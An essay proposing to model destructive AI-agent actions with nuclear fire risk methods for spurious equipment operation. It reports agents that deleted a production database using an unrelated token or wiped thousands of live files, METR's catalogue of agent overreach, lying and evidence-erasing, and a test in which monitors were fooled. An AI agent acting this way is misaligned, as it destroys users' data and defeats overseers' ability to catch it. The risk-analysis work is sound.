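# Modelling destructive actions by AI agents with the risk methods used for spurious equipment operation

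## What a spurious operation is and how risk assessments count it

A spurious operation is an event in which a circuit failure makes equipment start, stop or change position when nothing called for it. The term comes from fire safety at nuclear power plants, where burning control cables can start pumps and open valves. Engineers there have developed methods for estimating how often this happens and what harm follows. AI agents, which are AI models that act on computer systems through software tools, raise a similar problem when they delete data or change systems and nobody wanted them to. A risk model for such actions might be able to borrow its structure from the nuclear methods.

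Take a relief valve on a reactor's cooling system. It normally stays shut, and it opens to let steam out when the pressure gets too high or when operators want to bring the pressure down. It can fail to open when someone needs it, or it can open unbidden and let coolant escape. Reactors had trouble with valves stuck in each position in 1975. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, relief valves failed closed during a fire and so cut off the pump that was cooling the core, according to an event tree of the accident from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Greifswald in East Germany, a fire took out all active cooling of the core, and a relief valve then opened and would not close. The plant lost coolant over at least five hours, as NRC's *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001), a review of 25 fires, recounts. (The Greifswald valve opened because the reactor had lost its cooling,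 so this was not a spurious operation, but it does show the cost of an open valve. Oddly, the open valve also helped in the end: once the pressure had dropped, low-pressure pumps could push water in.)

The two failures call for opposite precautions. Adding a second relief valve beside the first makes it less likely that neither opens on demand, but it also adds another place for coolant to escape if a fault opens it. A failure to open does harm only when the valve is needed, so an analyst multiplies the rate of demands by the probability of failure. That calculation doesn't fit a valve that opens by itself, because it can do harm without a demand and may start the accident.

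### Fault trees, event trees and minimal cut sets

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists accident sequences and estimates how often each happens and how bad it is. For a reactor, the usual end point is core damage. The NRC published its first PRA in October 1975, seven months after the Browns Ferry fire. Woods, Salley and Nowlen write in *A Short History of Fire Safety Research* that regulation until then rested mainly on fixed rules, many borrowed from ordinary industrial plants.

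A PRA uses two kinds of diagram. To illustrate both, this section uses an invented cooling system that can lose its water through either of two pipes. The relief pipe has a relief valve and, behind it, a motor-driven block valve that an operator can shut if the relief valve opens by mistake. The drain pipe has two normally closed valves in a row, so it loses water only if both open.

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes through AND and OR gates. Here the unwanted event is "the system loses its water". An OR gate sits under it because water can leave by the relief pipe or the drain. Water leaves by the relief pipe only if the relief valve opens without a command and the block valve stays open, so an AND gate joins those two events. The block valve stays open if its motor fails or the operator does not notice. The drain also has an AND gate, because both of its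 valves must be open.

Multiplying out the gates gives three minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the unwanted event. Suppose a fire has already damaged the control cables, each of the three closed valves then has a 0.1 probability of opening spuriously, the block valve's motor fails with probability 0.02, and the operator misses the problem with probability 0.05.

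| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opens, block valve motor fails | 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Relief valve opens, operator does not notice | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Both drain valves open | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.010 |

The sum is 0.017, slightly above the exact answer of about 0.0168, because it double-counts cases where more than one cut set occurs. "Relief valve opens, motor fails, operator does not notice" would also drain the system, but it is not minimal, because removing either the motor failure or the operator's failure to notice leaves two events that are still enough to drain it.

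The two drain valves cause harm only if both open. This is a case of multiple spurious operations, meaning two or more spurious operations that together cause harm none of them would cause alone, and in this example it contributes more than everything else. Its entry is also the least trustworthy number in the table. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that the valves open independently, which is hard to believe when their cables are in the same burning tray. If the second valve opened in half the cases where the first did, the entry would be 0.05.

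An event tree starts from an event such as a fire and runs forward in time, forking at each safeguard according to whether it works. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities at its forks, and a fault tree can supply the probability at any one fork. In the NRC event tree of the Browns Ferry fire, one fork is whether operators could open the relief valves so that a low-pressure pump could supply water. Later forks are whether anyone repaired those valves after they failed closed, and whether normal shutdown cooling came back. The path that occurred ends without severe core damage, but for several other paths the tree lists that outcome as "perhaps".

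Ordinary plant models contain very few spurious operations. According to the NRC review of fires, they usually leave out cables because a cable hardly ever fails at random. Fire makes cable faults more likely, so analysts have to add these faults and their effects to the model. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, a 2004 draft of the standard procedure from the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, includes a separate step for finding equipment that could operate spuriously and threaten a safe shutdown.

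### What happened at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, two reactors at Browns Ferry were running at full power while workers resealed a hole where cables passed through a wall. They held a candle to the temporary seal to check for leaks, and it caught fire. The sealing material was highly combustible, according to NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), and a draft carried the fire to the far side of the wall, where the workers did not realise it was spreading. The fire burned for almost eight hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 628 of them were safety-related, and these served both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment.

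About twenty minutes after the fire began, the operator of Unit 1 saw that all the pumps in the emergency core cooling system had started. The plant owner's official report, which the Canadian group CCNR quotes, describes indicator lights glowing, dimming and going out at random. The operator shut down equipment that was not needed, "only to have them restart again".

Meanwhile the fire was disabling systems the operators did need. They improvised by lowering the reactor pressure through the relief valves so that a condensate booster pump, which is not an emergency pump, could supply water. The water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet to about 4 feet above the fuel.

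The control room saw indications that pumps had started, which is weaker evidence that fire can operate equipment than the pumps actually starting would be. A panel lamp draws very little current and can glow on a poor electrical contact that would never move a valve. NRC and EPRI's *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire (JACQUE-FIRE)*, whose first volume appeared in 2012, therefore excludes falsely lit panel lamps from its definition of a spurious operation. But a later examination of the Browns Ferry circuits, cited in the NRC review, found that shorts between conductors were the most plausible explanation for at least two of the reported starts. Experts were still arguing about how likely such events were into the early 2000s.

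The clearest case in that review is a 1982 fire at the Armenia nuclear plant, then in the Soviet Union. Cable damage closed the main generator breakers, which connected idle generators to the grid and set off further fires. A diesel generator disconnected from its emergency loads. A feedwater pump started without its lubricating oil pumps because the fault had bypassed the normal starting logic. Operators could not stop the pump from the control room, so electricians had to cut its power by hand. According to the review, spurious operations may have occurred in at least four of its 25 fires. The review rightly did not derive a probability from this count, because the fires were chosen for being severe or interesting.

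### How a damaged cable operates equipment

A control circuit sends power to a device, such as the coil that opens a valve, when someone closes a switch. Until then, the wire to the coil carries no power. Fire can damage the cable in three basic ways.

- **Open circuit:** the conductor breaks and current can no longer flow along it.
- **Short to ground:** the insulation fails and the conductor touches earthed metal, which often blows a fuse and leaves the circuit without power.
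- **Hot short:** the insulation fails and a live conductor touches one that should be dead. The coil gets power just as if someone had closed the switch.

An open circuit or a short to ground usually leaves equipment unable to respond. A hot short, by contrast, can start a pump or open a valve, but only if the live conductor reaches the right wire and supplies enough current.

The 2012 volume distinguishes hot shorts by the route the current takes. An intra-cable hot short joins two conductors inside one cable. An inter-cable hot short joins conductors in two cables that share a raceway, the tray or pipe that carries them. In a ground fault equivalent hot short, the live conductor and the target conductor both touch earthed metal, such as a tray, and current passes between them through the metal, so the cables need not lie in the same tray. This can happen in ungrounded circuits, which have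 no deliberate connection to earth.

This failure mode turned up in fire tests of direct-current circuits. EPRI describes it as newly identified in its preface to the second volume of *JACQUE-FIRE* (2014), a joint study with NRC, and lists it among several changes that might oblige plants to update older analyses. Further cable fire tests were still adding to the list of mechanisms more than 35 years after the Browns Ferry fire.

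Whether the equipment returns to its original state when the fault ends depends on the circuit. A solenoid valve stays in its new position only while its coil is energised, so it returns when the hot short becomes a short to ground or an open circuit. A pump, or a motor-operated valve with a latching circuit, stays in its new state after even a brief pulse.

### The chain of probabilities

The NRC review writes the frequency of core damage from fire as a product of three terms: how often a fire occurs, the probability that it damages a given set of equipment, and the probability that operators then fail to recover the plant. The analyst adds up this product over all the fires, sets of damage and plant responses. Spurious operation has no term of its own there. The 2014 volume supplies one, the conditional probability of a spurious operation given that fire has damaged the cable. (A conditional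 probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened.) For a single scenario the chain becomes:

frequency of harm = fire frequency × P(cable damage, given the fire) × P(spurious operation, given the damage) × P(safeguards and recovery fail, given all of that)

With illustrative numbers, one fire per hundred years in a given room, a 0.1 chance that it damages the cable, a 0.3 chance that the damage opens the valve and a 0.02 chance that nothing stops the consequences:

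0.01 per year × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.000006 per year

That is about once in 170,000 years, for one valve and one room. The total frequency for a whole plant is much higher. Woods and colleagues note that in many fire assessments, the estimated frequency of core damage from fire is at least once in 10,000 years, or fire accounts for more than a fifth of the plant's total risk.

The first factor is a rate, and each of the others is a probability conditional on the factors before it. The last one is easy to get wrong. The fire that started the pumps at Browns Ferry also disabled cooling systems and made the instruments unreliable, so the reliability of the safeguards under normal conditions is the wrong figure to use. Using 0.001 for the last factor instead of 0.02 would make the result twenty times too low.

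Splitting the chain this way also lets an experimenter burn cables in a laboratory and count how often the valve opens without knowing how often plants catch fire. Both *JACQUE-FIRE* panels took the cable damage as given and left others to estimate the likelihood of a fire.

### From circuits to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that acts through tools and permissions. It is given a task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result and chooses again. Tools are the software that carries out these actions, and permissions determine which systems the tools can access. The model itself produces only text, but when it has tools and administrator access to a database, a single line of that text can delete a table of customer records.

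An AI agent takes an unintended destructive action when it damages or removes something without its user or operator wanting it to. Agents have already done this in real systems. The distinction between the two valve failures applies directly to agents. An agent in charge of backups can fail to make one, or it can erase existing ones. Counting completed tasks will reveal a missing backup but may not reveal an erased one, since an agent can finish its task and delete something else along the way.

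The chain also has a plausible counterpart for AI agents. A triggering condition takes the place of the fire. This is a circumstance that makes an unintended action much more likely, as fire damage does for a circuit. An ambiguous instruction might be one. An analyst would estimate how often such conditions arise, how likely one is to reach an agent with permission to do damage, how likely the agent then is to take the destructive action, and how likely it is that confirmation prompts, access limits and backups all fail to prevent or undo it.

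Nobody appears to have published an application of the spurious-operation methods to AI agents, so this correspondence is an untested proposal. An obvious objection is that a damaged cable has no goal, whereas an agent may choose a destructive action because it serves the task. Cables of the same type also fail similarly enough in similar fires for tests to yield usable probabilities, while an agent's behaviour depends on the wording of its task and changes when a developer swaps in a new model. The open questions are which destructive actions can reasonably be treated like circuit faults, whether anyone can estimate their probabilities, singly and in combination, and where the comparison fails.

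## Deciding which agent actions fit the circuit-fault model

If two valves have the same type of cable and control circuit, cable damage is equally likely to open either one, even if opening one would drain a reactor and opening the other would have no significant effect. A laboratory test result for one valve therefore applies to the other. The circuit-fault model fits an agent's destructive action to the extent that the action's probability depends on the agent's circumstances and not on what the action would achieve.

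The table below pairs each element of the circuit model with its nearest equivalent for an agent.

| In the plant | For an AI agent | How well the pair holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Triggering condition, such as an ambiguous instruction or an obstacle in the task | Partly. Plants recognise and record their fires, but many triggering conditions become obvious only after the damage. |
| Cable | Permission path: the credentials, tools and network access that carry a command from the agent to a system | Well, if the path is fixed. An analyst can trace it in advance, as an engineer traces a cable. But an agent may find a path that nobody listed. |
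| End device, such as a valve | Tool call, meaning the operation that runs when the agent uses a tool | Very well. A valve opens whenever its coil gets power, and a delete function deletes whenever it receives a valid request. |
| Hot short | Unwanted command | Partly. The effect on the device is the same, but an agent may have issued the command for a reason. |
| Clearing of the fault | Reversal of the action | Poorly. A solenoid valve goes back by itself when the hot short ends. A deleted file stays deleted until someone restores it. |

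The last pair needs changing. A deletion is more like a valve with a latching circuit, which stays open after the hot short ends. The relevant duration is how long the old state can be recovered, such as the two days for which a hosting company might keep deleted data. This duration belongs in the final factor of the chain, with the other safeguards.

The table has no separate row for the AI model. The analyst treats the model as a black box that sometimes sends an unwanted command, and tries to measure how often it does. The cable tests provide some precedent for this, since they also count the device's operations without predicting which conductors will touch.

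### The nearest published work

Two papers from 2025 adapt nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, though at a more general level. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it has the means to do. They then trace how these could lead to harm in society and estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway within coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

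Wisakanto and colleagues take the general approach of PRA from nuclear power, but they are sceptical about fault trees and component failure rates, on which spurious-operation analysis depends. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided this way. Its behaviour also changes with retraining and new releases, and it can fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree. For a traditional risk assessor, they write, this is like modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

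The objection about components is weaker here than for AI risk in general, because the tokens, access rules, delete functions and backups around an agent are ordinary software that an analyst can divide into parts without dividing the model. Retraining is more of a nuisance, since every new model needs new tests. The serious concern is that agents may fail in new ways, and at least one real incident supports it.

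The framework also leaves a lot to judgement. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from the same project, warns that different assessors may give inconsistent probabilities for scenarios without precedent, and that predefined categories may anchor their thinking. The second warning also applies to the table above, because someone who starts from hot shorts will tend to find things that resemble them.

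Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, review the classical techniques and suggest how to adapt them. The techniques include fault and event trees, failure mode and effects analysis (which examines how each part of a system can fail) and Bayesian networks (which represent how the probabilities of different events depend on one another). Touzet and colleagues also compare the nuclear industry with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. The researchers consider current AI models too opaque to offer many such guarantees.

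One of the reviewed techniques, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), comes fairly close to the idea of a spurious operation. For every command in a system, analysts ask what harm would follow if it were given when it should not be. This is a good way to find events, but it does not produce probabilities. Touzet and colleagues also say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events, which was also the problem with the two drain valves.

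Neither paper appears to use anything specific to spurious operations, such as the conditional probability of an unwanted actuation given damage, or the search for pairs of actuations that cause harm only in combination. Without a direct application to examine, the best available way to test the table is to apply it to real incidents.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day.

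The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier, which deleted the production database and its backups. This took nine seconds, and no step required confirmation.

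On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote all this before anyone had recovered the data, and some of it needs correcting, mainly what he said about the backups. He believed they were gone because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, as its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had spread to the customer's own backups and made them look unavailable. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the company restored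 the data within 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Crane announced the recovery within three days of the deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete.

Crane complained that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that the token in this case had account-wide access, the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Crane seems to have been wrong that every token carried full authority, though a customer would probably have ended up with one that did.

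Nobody seriously disputes that the confirmation was missing. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletions through the older API route that the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

Several rows of the table describe this incident well. The triggering condition was the credential mismatch. Like a valve responding to a signal, Railway's delete function ran the request just as it would have run one from an automated deployment script. Recovery depended on copies elsewhere because the deletion's effect would not end on its own.

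The cable row fits the agent case less well. The domain token resembled the neighbouring cable in an inter-cable hot short, since it was not meant for use with the delete function. An engineer can list the cables that share a tray with the valve's own, but the equivalent list for an agent would include every credential in every file it can read, including those nobody meant it to have. PocketOS had no such list, and Crane did not know what the token could do. Even a complete list would capture only part of the problem, because this agent searched for a token, whereas cables touch by accident.

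It is harder to say whether the deletion was a mistake. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also cited a standing rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Read literally, the rule covered only Git, a tool that records a project's history, and not deleting a volume at a hosting company, but it was clearly meant to prevent destructive actions nobody had requested. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything when asked. The sequence of actions is better evidence. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for the job.

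### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well. The problem began when the agent had to rebuild a testing environment.

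The fullest account is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something": Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files). The developer had asked for an update to a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case within the live project. The script did not delete the junctions themselves, but it followed them into subfolders and erased their contents.

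The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 of the files belonged to the old mirror, so about seven in every eight deletions removed files the developer wanted to keep. The script also deleted part of the folder where Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Only after the script had finished did the agent write a message telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

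The only evidence for all of this is one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. The mechanism is still believable, because a cleanup script written by a human could easily contain the same error.

The circuit model suits this incident much better than it suits PocketOS. The junctions were the triggering condition, and they were on the disk before the agent started. The permission path was the agent's ordinary access to files, with no borrowed credential. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can touch, but Antipov points out that on Windows the built-in version works only with WSL2, an added Linux layer. An experimenter could also reproduce the incident by filling a disposable folder with junctions,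 asking an agent a few hundred times to refresh the mirror, and counting the runs in which files outside the folder vanish. This test would closely resemble burning a cable and watching the valve.

### METR's catalogue of deliberate cases

Two incidents are too few to show what agents usually do. The most careful collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It includes cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In June 2026 it contained 44 incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same number after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

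METR took 18 of the 44 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public ones, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share is probably due more to how much it publishes than to how its models behave.

METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples of overreach, such as breaking out of a restricted environment and using resources without permission, and of deception, such as lying to users and erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, ranging from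 staying within the task's bounds to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown attempt. An AI grader then ranks incidents within each tier. It considers how hard the same actions would have been for a human when ranking overreach, and how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably when ranking deception.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

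These counts can't be used to estimate a probability, for the same reason that the NRC's review of 25 severe fires couldn't. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and, after a quick look, picked the most interesting, and nobody knows how many agent runs produced the public cases. The catalogue also includes only deliberate acts, so the junction incident would not qualify regardless of how many files it destroyed.

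Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a much looser collection that does include accidents. It gathers 3,607 public complaints from users about agents, 622 of which a language model labelled as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and the labels do not separate an agent that misread a folder from one that knew it was exceeding its instructions. So apparently nobody has counted destructive mistakes separately.

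### Mistakes, overreach and concealment

That distinction suggests sorting destructive actions into three classes. In mistaken execution, the agent tries to do what the user asked but gets the target or the effect wrong. In knowing overreach, it goes beyond what the user allowed because doing so helps with the task. In concealed action, it also hides what it has done. To identify mistaken execution, it helps to ask whether accurate information about the target would have stopped the agent. If the agent in the junction incident had recognized that the folders led to live files, it would presumably have left them alone, because nothing the developer asked for required deleting them.

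Mistaken execution fits the circuit-fault model well. Its probability depends on things an experimenter can vary, such as the folder layout, the wording of the request and the choice of model. The mistake also serves no purpose, so the agent has no reason to seek another route if an access limit blocks the deletion. The fit isn't perfect, because an agent may check more carefully when files look important, whereas a cable fault is just as likely on an important valve as on any other. But an experimenter can measure that effect by repeating the test with files that look more valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar case that didn't involve a Windows junction, in which the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

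Knowing overreach partly fits the circuit-fault model. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took overreaching or deceptive actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. This gives the analyst a triggering condition, since a tester can make a task harder or block the obvious solution and count how often such actions follow. The model's factor for safeguards fits less well. An engineer who moves a cable out of a dangerous tray removes that cable's contribution to the risk, but an agent that finds one route closed may try another. Estimates for this class therefore need to come from tests with the real safeguards in place, not from multiplying separately measured rates of bad commands and safeguard failure.

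The PocketOS incident belongs mostly here, though it also involved a mistake. If the agent's explanation is right, accurate information would have saved the production database, but it would not have stopped the agent from using a token meant for something else to delete a staging volume that nobody had asked it to delete. A fault tree could put two basic events under an AND gate, "agent deletes a volume without permission" and "the volume holds production data". Testing agents in staging environments could supply a figure for the first, and an audit of the company's storage could show whether the second is true.

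Concealed actions fit the circuit-fault model poorly. In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every valve that a damaged cable opens, but a count of an agent's concealed actions omits those that stayed hidden, so the count becomes less informative as agents become more capable. The probability that monitoring fails also depends on the agent. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless judged that current models would find this very hard, because the researcher had planned the attack in private notes, and monitors that could read those notes would have caught it almost immediately. The same monitor could therefore be reliable against one agent and nearly useless against another that can plan without writing its plans down, so testing the monitor alone would not give a failure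 probability that holds for both.

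## Listing harmful actions and combinations and putting them in a fault tree

If a fire could operate any of 50 devices in a plant, there are 1,225 possible pairs of spurious operations, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. An AI agent with ten tools that can each change five things has 50 possible actions and therefore the same numbers of combinations. Order can also matter, because silencing an alarm does more harm before a faulty program goes live than after someone has answered the alarm. Counting each order separately gives 2,450 pairs and 117,600 triples.

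Few of these combinations do more harm than their members would do separately, and those few are hard to find. Plant engineers start from combinations that other plants have already found, then work backwards from the functions their own plant must not lose, rather than going through every combination. The standard US procedure is *Guidance for Post Fire Safe Shutdown Circuit Analysis* (2019), usually known as NEI 00-01, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

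### How plants build the list

NEI 00-01 contains a generic list of scenarios for each type of reactor. To compile the lists, the institute asked every US plant which combinations had come up in its safety analyses, risk assessments and government inspections. It then tried the draft lists at pilot plants and revised them. In a typical scenario, a relief valve opens spuriously and the block valve behind it fails to close.

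Engineers at each plant compare the generic list with the plant's design. They can drop a scenario if the plant has neither the equipment nor anything similar, or if the design makes the scenario impossible or harmless. But if the only protection is the route of a cable, the design of a circuit or a practice such as keeping a breaker open, they keep the scenario on the list and record the protection as their reason for accepting it. Anyone who plans to reroute the cable or close the breaker years later can then see from the entry that they need to check what that would do.

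The engineers also reread old analyses of single spurious operations. If an earlier analyst decided that one valve opening did not matter because a second valve downstream would hold the water back, the two valves opening together become a candidate combination. Any combination that leaves less time to respond is also a candidate. If operators have 20 minutes to close a leaking path and a second spurious operation cuts this to 10, their planned response may no longer work.

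An expert panel then meets for two to four days. Its members cover fire protection, shutdown analysis, risk assessment, plant operations, plant systems and electrical circuits. They take one safety function at a time, such as removing heat from the core, and follow each flow path on the piping drawings, looking for "choke points" where a few failures would defeat the function. Near the end they try combining scenarios, including some that seemed too minor to matter alone. They also record which scenarios they reject and why.

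Drawings can be wrong, so EPRI and NRC provide for walkdowns, in which analysts inspect the plant itself, when selecting equipment and tracing cables.

### Using cut sets as a search tool

The panel can also get suggestions from the plant's ordinary risk model. Random spurious operations are so rare in that model that cut sets containing them rank near the bottom of the results or are discarded by the software. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore suggests assigning a probability of 1 to every spurious operation that a fire could cause and solving the model again. The results are useless as estimates of risk, but the cut sets that rise to the top show which spurious operations depend least on other unlikely failures to cause core damage.

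The pilot study at the McGuire plant in North Carolina did this, and it also disabled each of the two main electrical supplies in turn to simulate a fire in the switchgear. One open relief valve can appear in hundreds of cut sets, each with a different way of losing the water supply, so analysts group the cut sets and start with the groups that need the fewest events. According to the institute, this method is the most likely to reveal missing scenarios in support systems, such as cooling water for other equipment.

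Minimal cut sets shorten the list a great deal. If two particular valves opening is enough to cause the harm, the 48 triples and 1,128 sets of four that contain both valves do not need their own entries. Location shortens the list further, because a combination needs a remedy only if one fire could damage the cables of all its devices. Engineers therefore check whether those cables share a fire area, which is a part of the plant with barriers strong enough to contain a fire.

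Even so, the institute expects a full search to produce "hundreds of thousands of possible component combinations", which the panel has to screen. Keeping too many would also be dangerous, because each scenario on the list may need an operator action, and longer fire procedures make operators more likely to fail at the most important actions. A company that requires human approval for every conceivable agent action runs a similar risk, because people who see hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

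### Leibstadt and Kuosheng

The Leibstadt plant in Switzerland applied the procedure to 47 generic scenarios, 45 from NEI 00-01 and two from an association of reactor owners. *Evaluation of Fire-Induced Multiple Spurious Operations at Leibstadt NPP* (Stoyanova, Zvoncek and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 of them needed detailed study using wiring diagrams, piping drawings and walkdown findings. Of the 47 scenarios, 29 applied to the plant. These counts show that most scenarios stayed in the model, although the paper's summary describes the majority as screened out.

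The analysts rejected as improbable a scenario in which reactor water escapes through the system that cleans it. The control cables for the valves run separately except in the main control room. A fire there would have to open four valves in the right order, and an interlock would hold one of them shut.

The analysts were more cautious about the control room in general. An operator at Leibstadt has to press two buttons to send a command, one for the action and one to release it. The analysts kept the possibility of a fire producing both signals at once in the model, because nobody could predict the order and timing of faults inside a shared cabinet. The plant's operators thought such an event was unlikely.

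The Leibstadt panel found no combinations missing from the generic list. This is only mild evidence that the list is complete, because the panel started from the list and the outside reviewer was one of its main contributors. The exercise did improve the model, which had treated a spurious opening of the relief valves as irreversible. The analysts added an operator action to close the valves again.

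*The fire scenario study for the Multiple Spurious Operation via BWR* (Hsu, Chiu and Hsu, 2022) modelled 2,918 scenarios at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan and attributed 57.75% of the plant's fire risk to multiple spurious operations. The count is much higher than Leibstadt's mostly because the Kuosheng study counted a combination again for each cable, tray or piece of equipment that might start the fire, rather than counting each kind of combination once.

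The worst Kuosheng scenario begins with a switchgear fire that makes several valves open and send cooling water to the wrong place. The fire has a frequency of 0.0000752 per year and causes the spurious operations with a probability of 0.861. These raise the probability of core damage from about 0.0002 to 0.0356:

0.0000752 per year × 0.861 × (0.0356 − 0.0002) = 0.0000023 per year

The subtraction removes the risk that the fire would have posed anyway, which the plant's model already includes.

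To keep the work manageable, Hsu and colleagues merged the combinations that shared a cable tray or a room. They assumed that all the affected equipment was lost and used the probability of the most likely hot short. They call the results relatively conservative, which is probably true of the damage. But if either of two combinations would do nearly as much harm alone as both together, using only the larger probability can understate how often at least one occurs.

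An analyst modelling an agent would benefit from counting harmful combinations the way Leibstadt did. A group of people can discuss a few dozen of them, and a computer can then match each one with the triggering conditions.

### "Incredible" and "implausible"

Some combinations should be left out of the model, and plant engineers have agreed terms for these. The terms come from a panel of electrical experts that ranked the phenomena behind circuit failures for the 2012 volume of NRC and EPRI's *Joint Assessment of Cable Damage and Quantification of Effects from Fire*. Engineers call it the PIRT panel, short for "phenomena identification and ranking table".

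NEI 00-01 defines an "incredible" event as one that the panel concluded will not occur, because it had found no case of it and no credible engineering argument for how a fire could cause it. An "implausible" event is possible in theory, but it needs such an unlikely set of circumstances that its probability is statistically insignificant. The panel had found no case of this either, in a plant or in a fire test.

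Whether a combination is judged credible can depend on a detail such as the cable insulation. Some valve circuits operate only if two hot shorts occur at once. If the current for both has to come from neighbouring cables, the tables that NRC and EPRI published in 2014 mark the event as incredible for thermoset insulation, which does not melt. For thermoplastic insulation, which melts, they give an average probability of 0.0053 for one such circuit. According to the same volume, analysts should still check that their circuit analysis covers the implausible failure modes as well as the possible ones.

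Both verdicts could change because they depend partly on nobody having seen the event. NRC and EPRI revised some of the panel's findings in a third volume, in light of the later probability estimates.

For AI agents, "incredible" and "implausible" need a stricter rule. An analyst should call an action incredible only when something outside the AI model prevents it, such as storage that refuses every request to delete a backup for its first 30 days. If the only evidence is that the agent has never tried the action, the analyst can call it implausible at most. Before April 2026, a panel at PocketOS might well have judged it implausible that an agent fixing a test environment would find an unrelated token and use it to delete the production database. Implausible actions should therefore stay in the risk model with a small probability, and the panel should reconsider them whenever the company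 changes the agent's AI model or permissions.

### Adding spurious operations to a fault tree

Most events in an ordinary plant's fault trees are failures to act, such as "relief valve fails to open". NRC and EPRI describe two ways to add spurious operations. An analyst can look for an existing event for the random version of the fault, such as "valve fails to remain closed", and replace its tiny probability with the much larger one that applies after cable damage, or add a new basic event before solving the model. Either way, the event must count only in fires that damage the valve's control cable, because otherwise a fire at one end of the modelled plant could open valves at the other.

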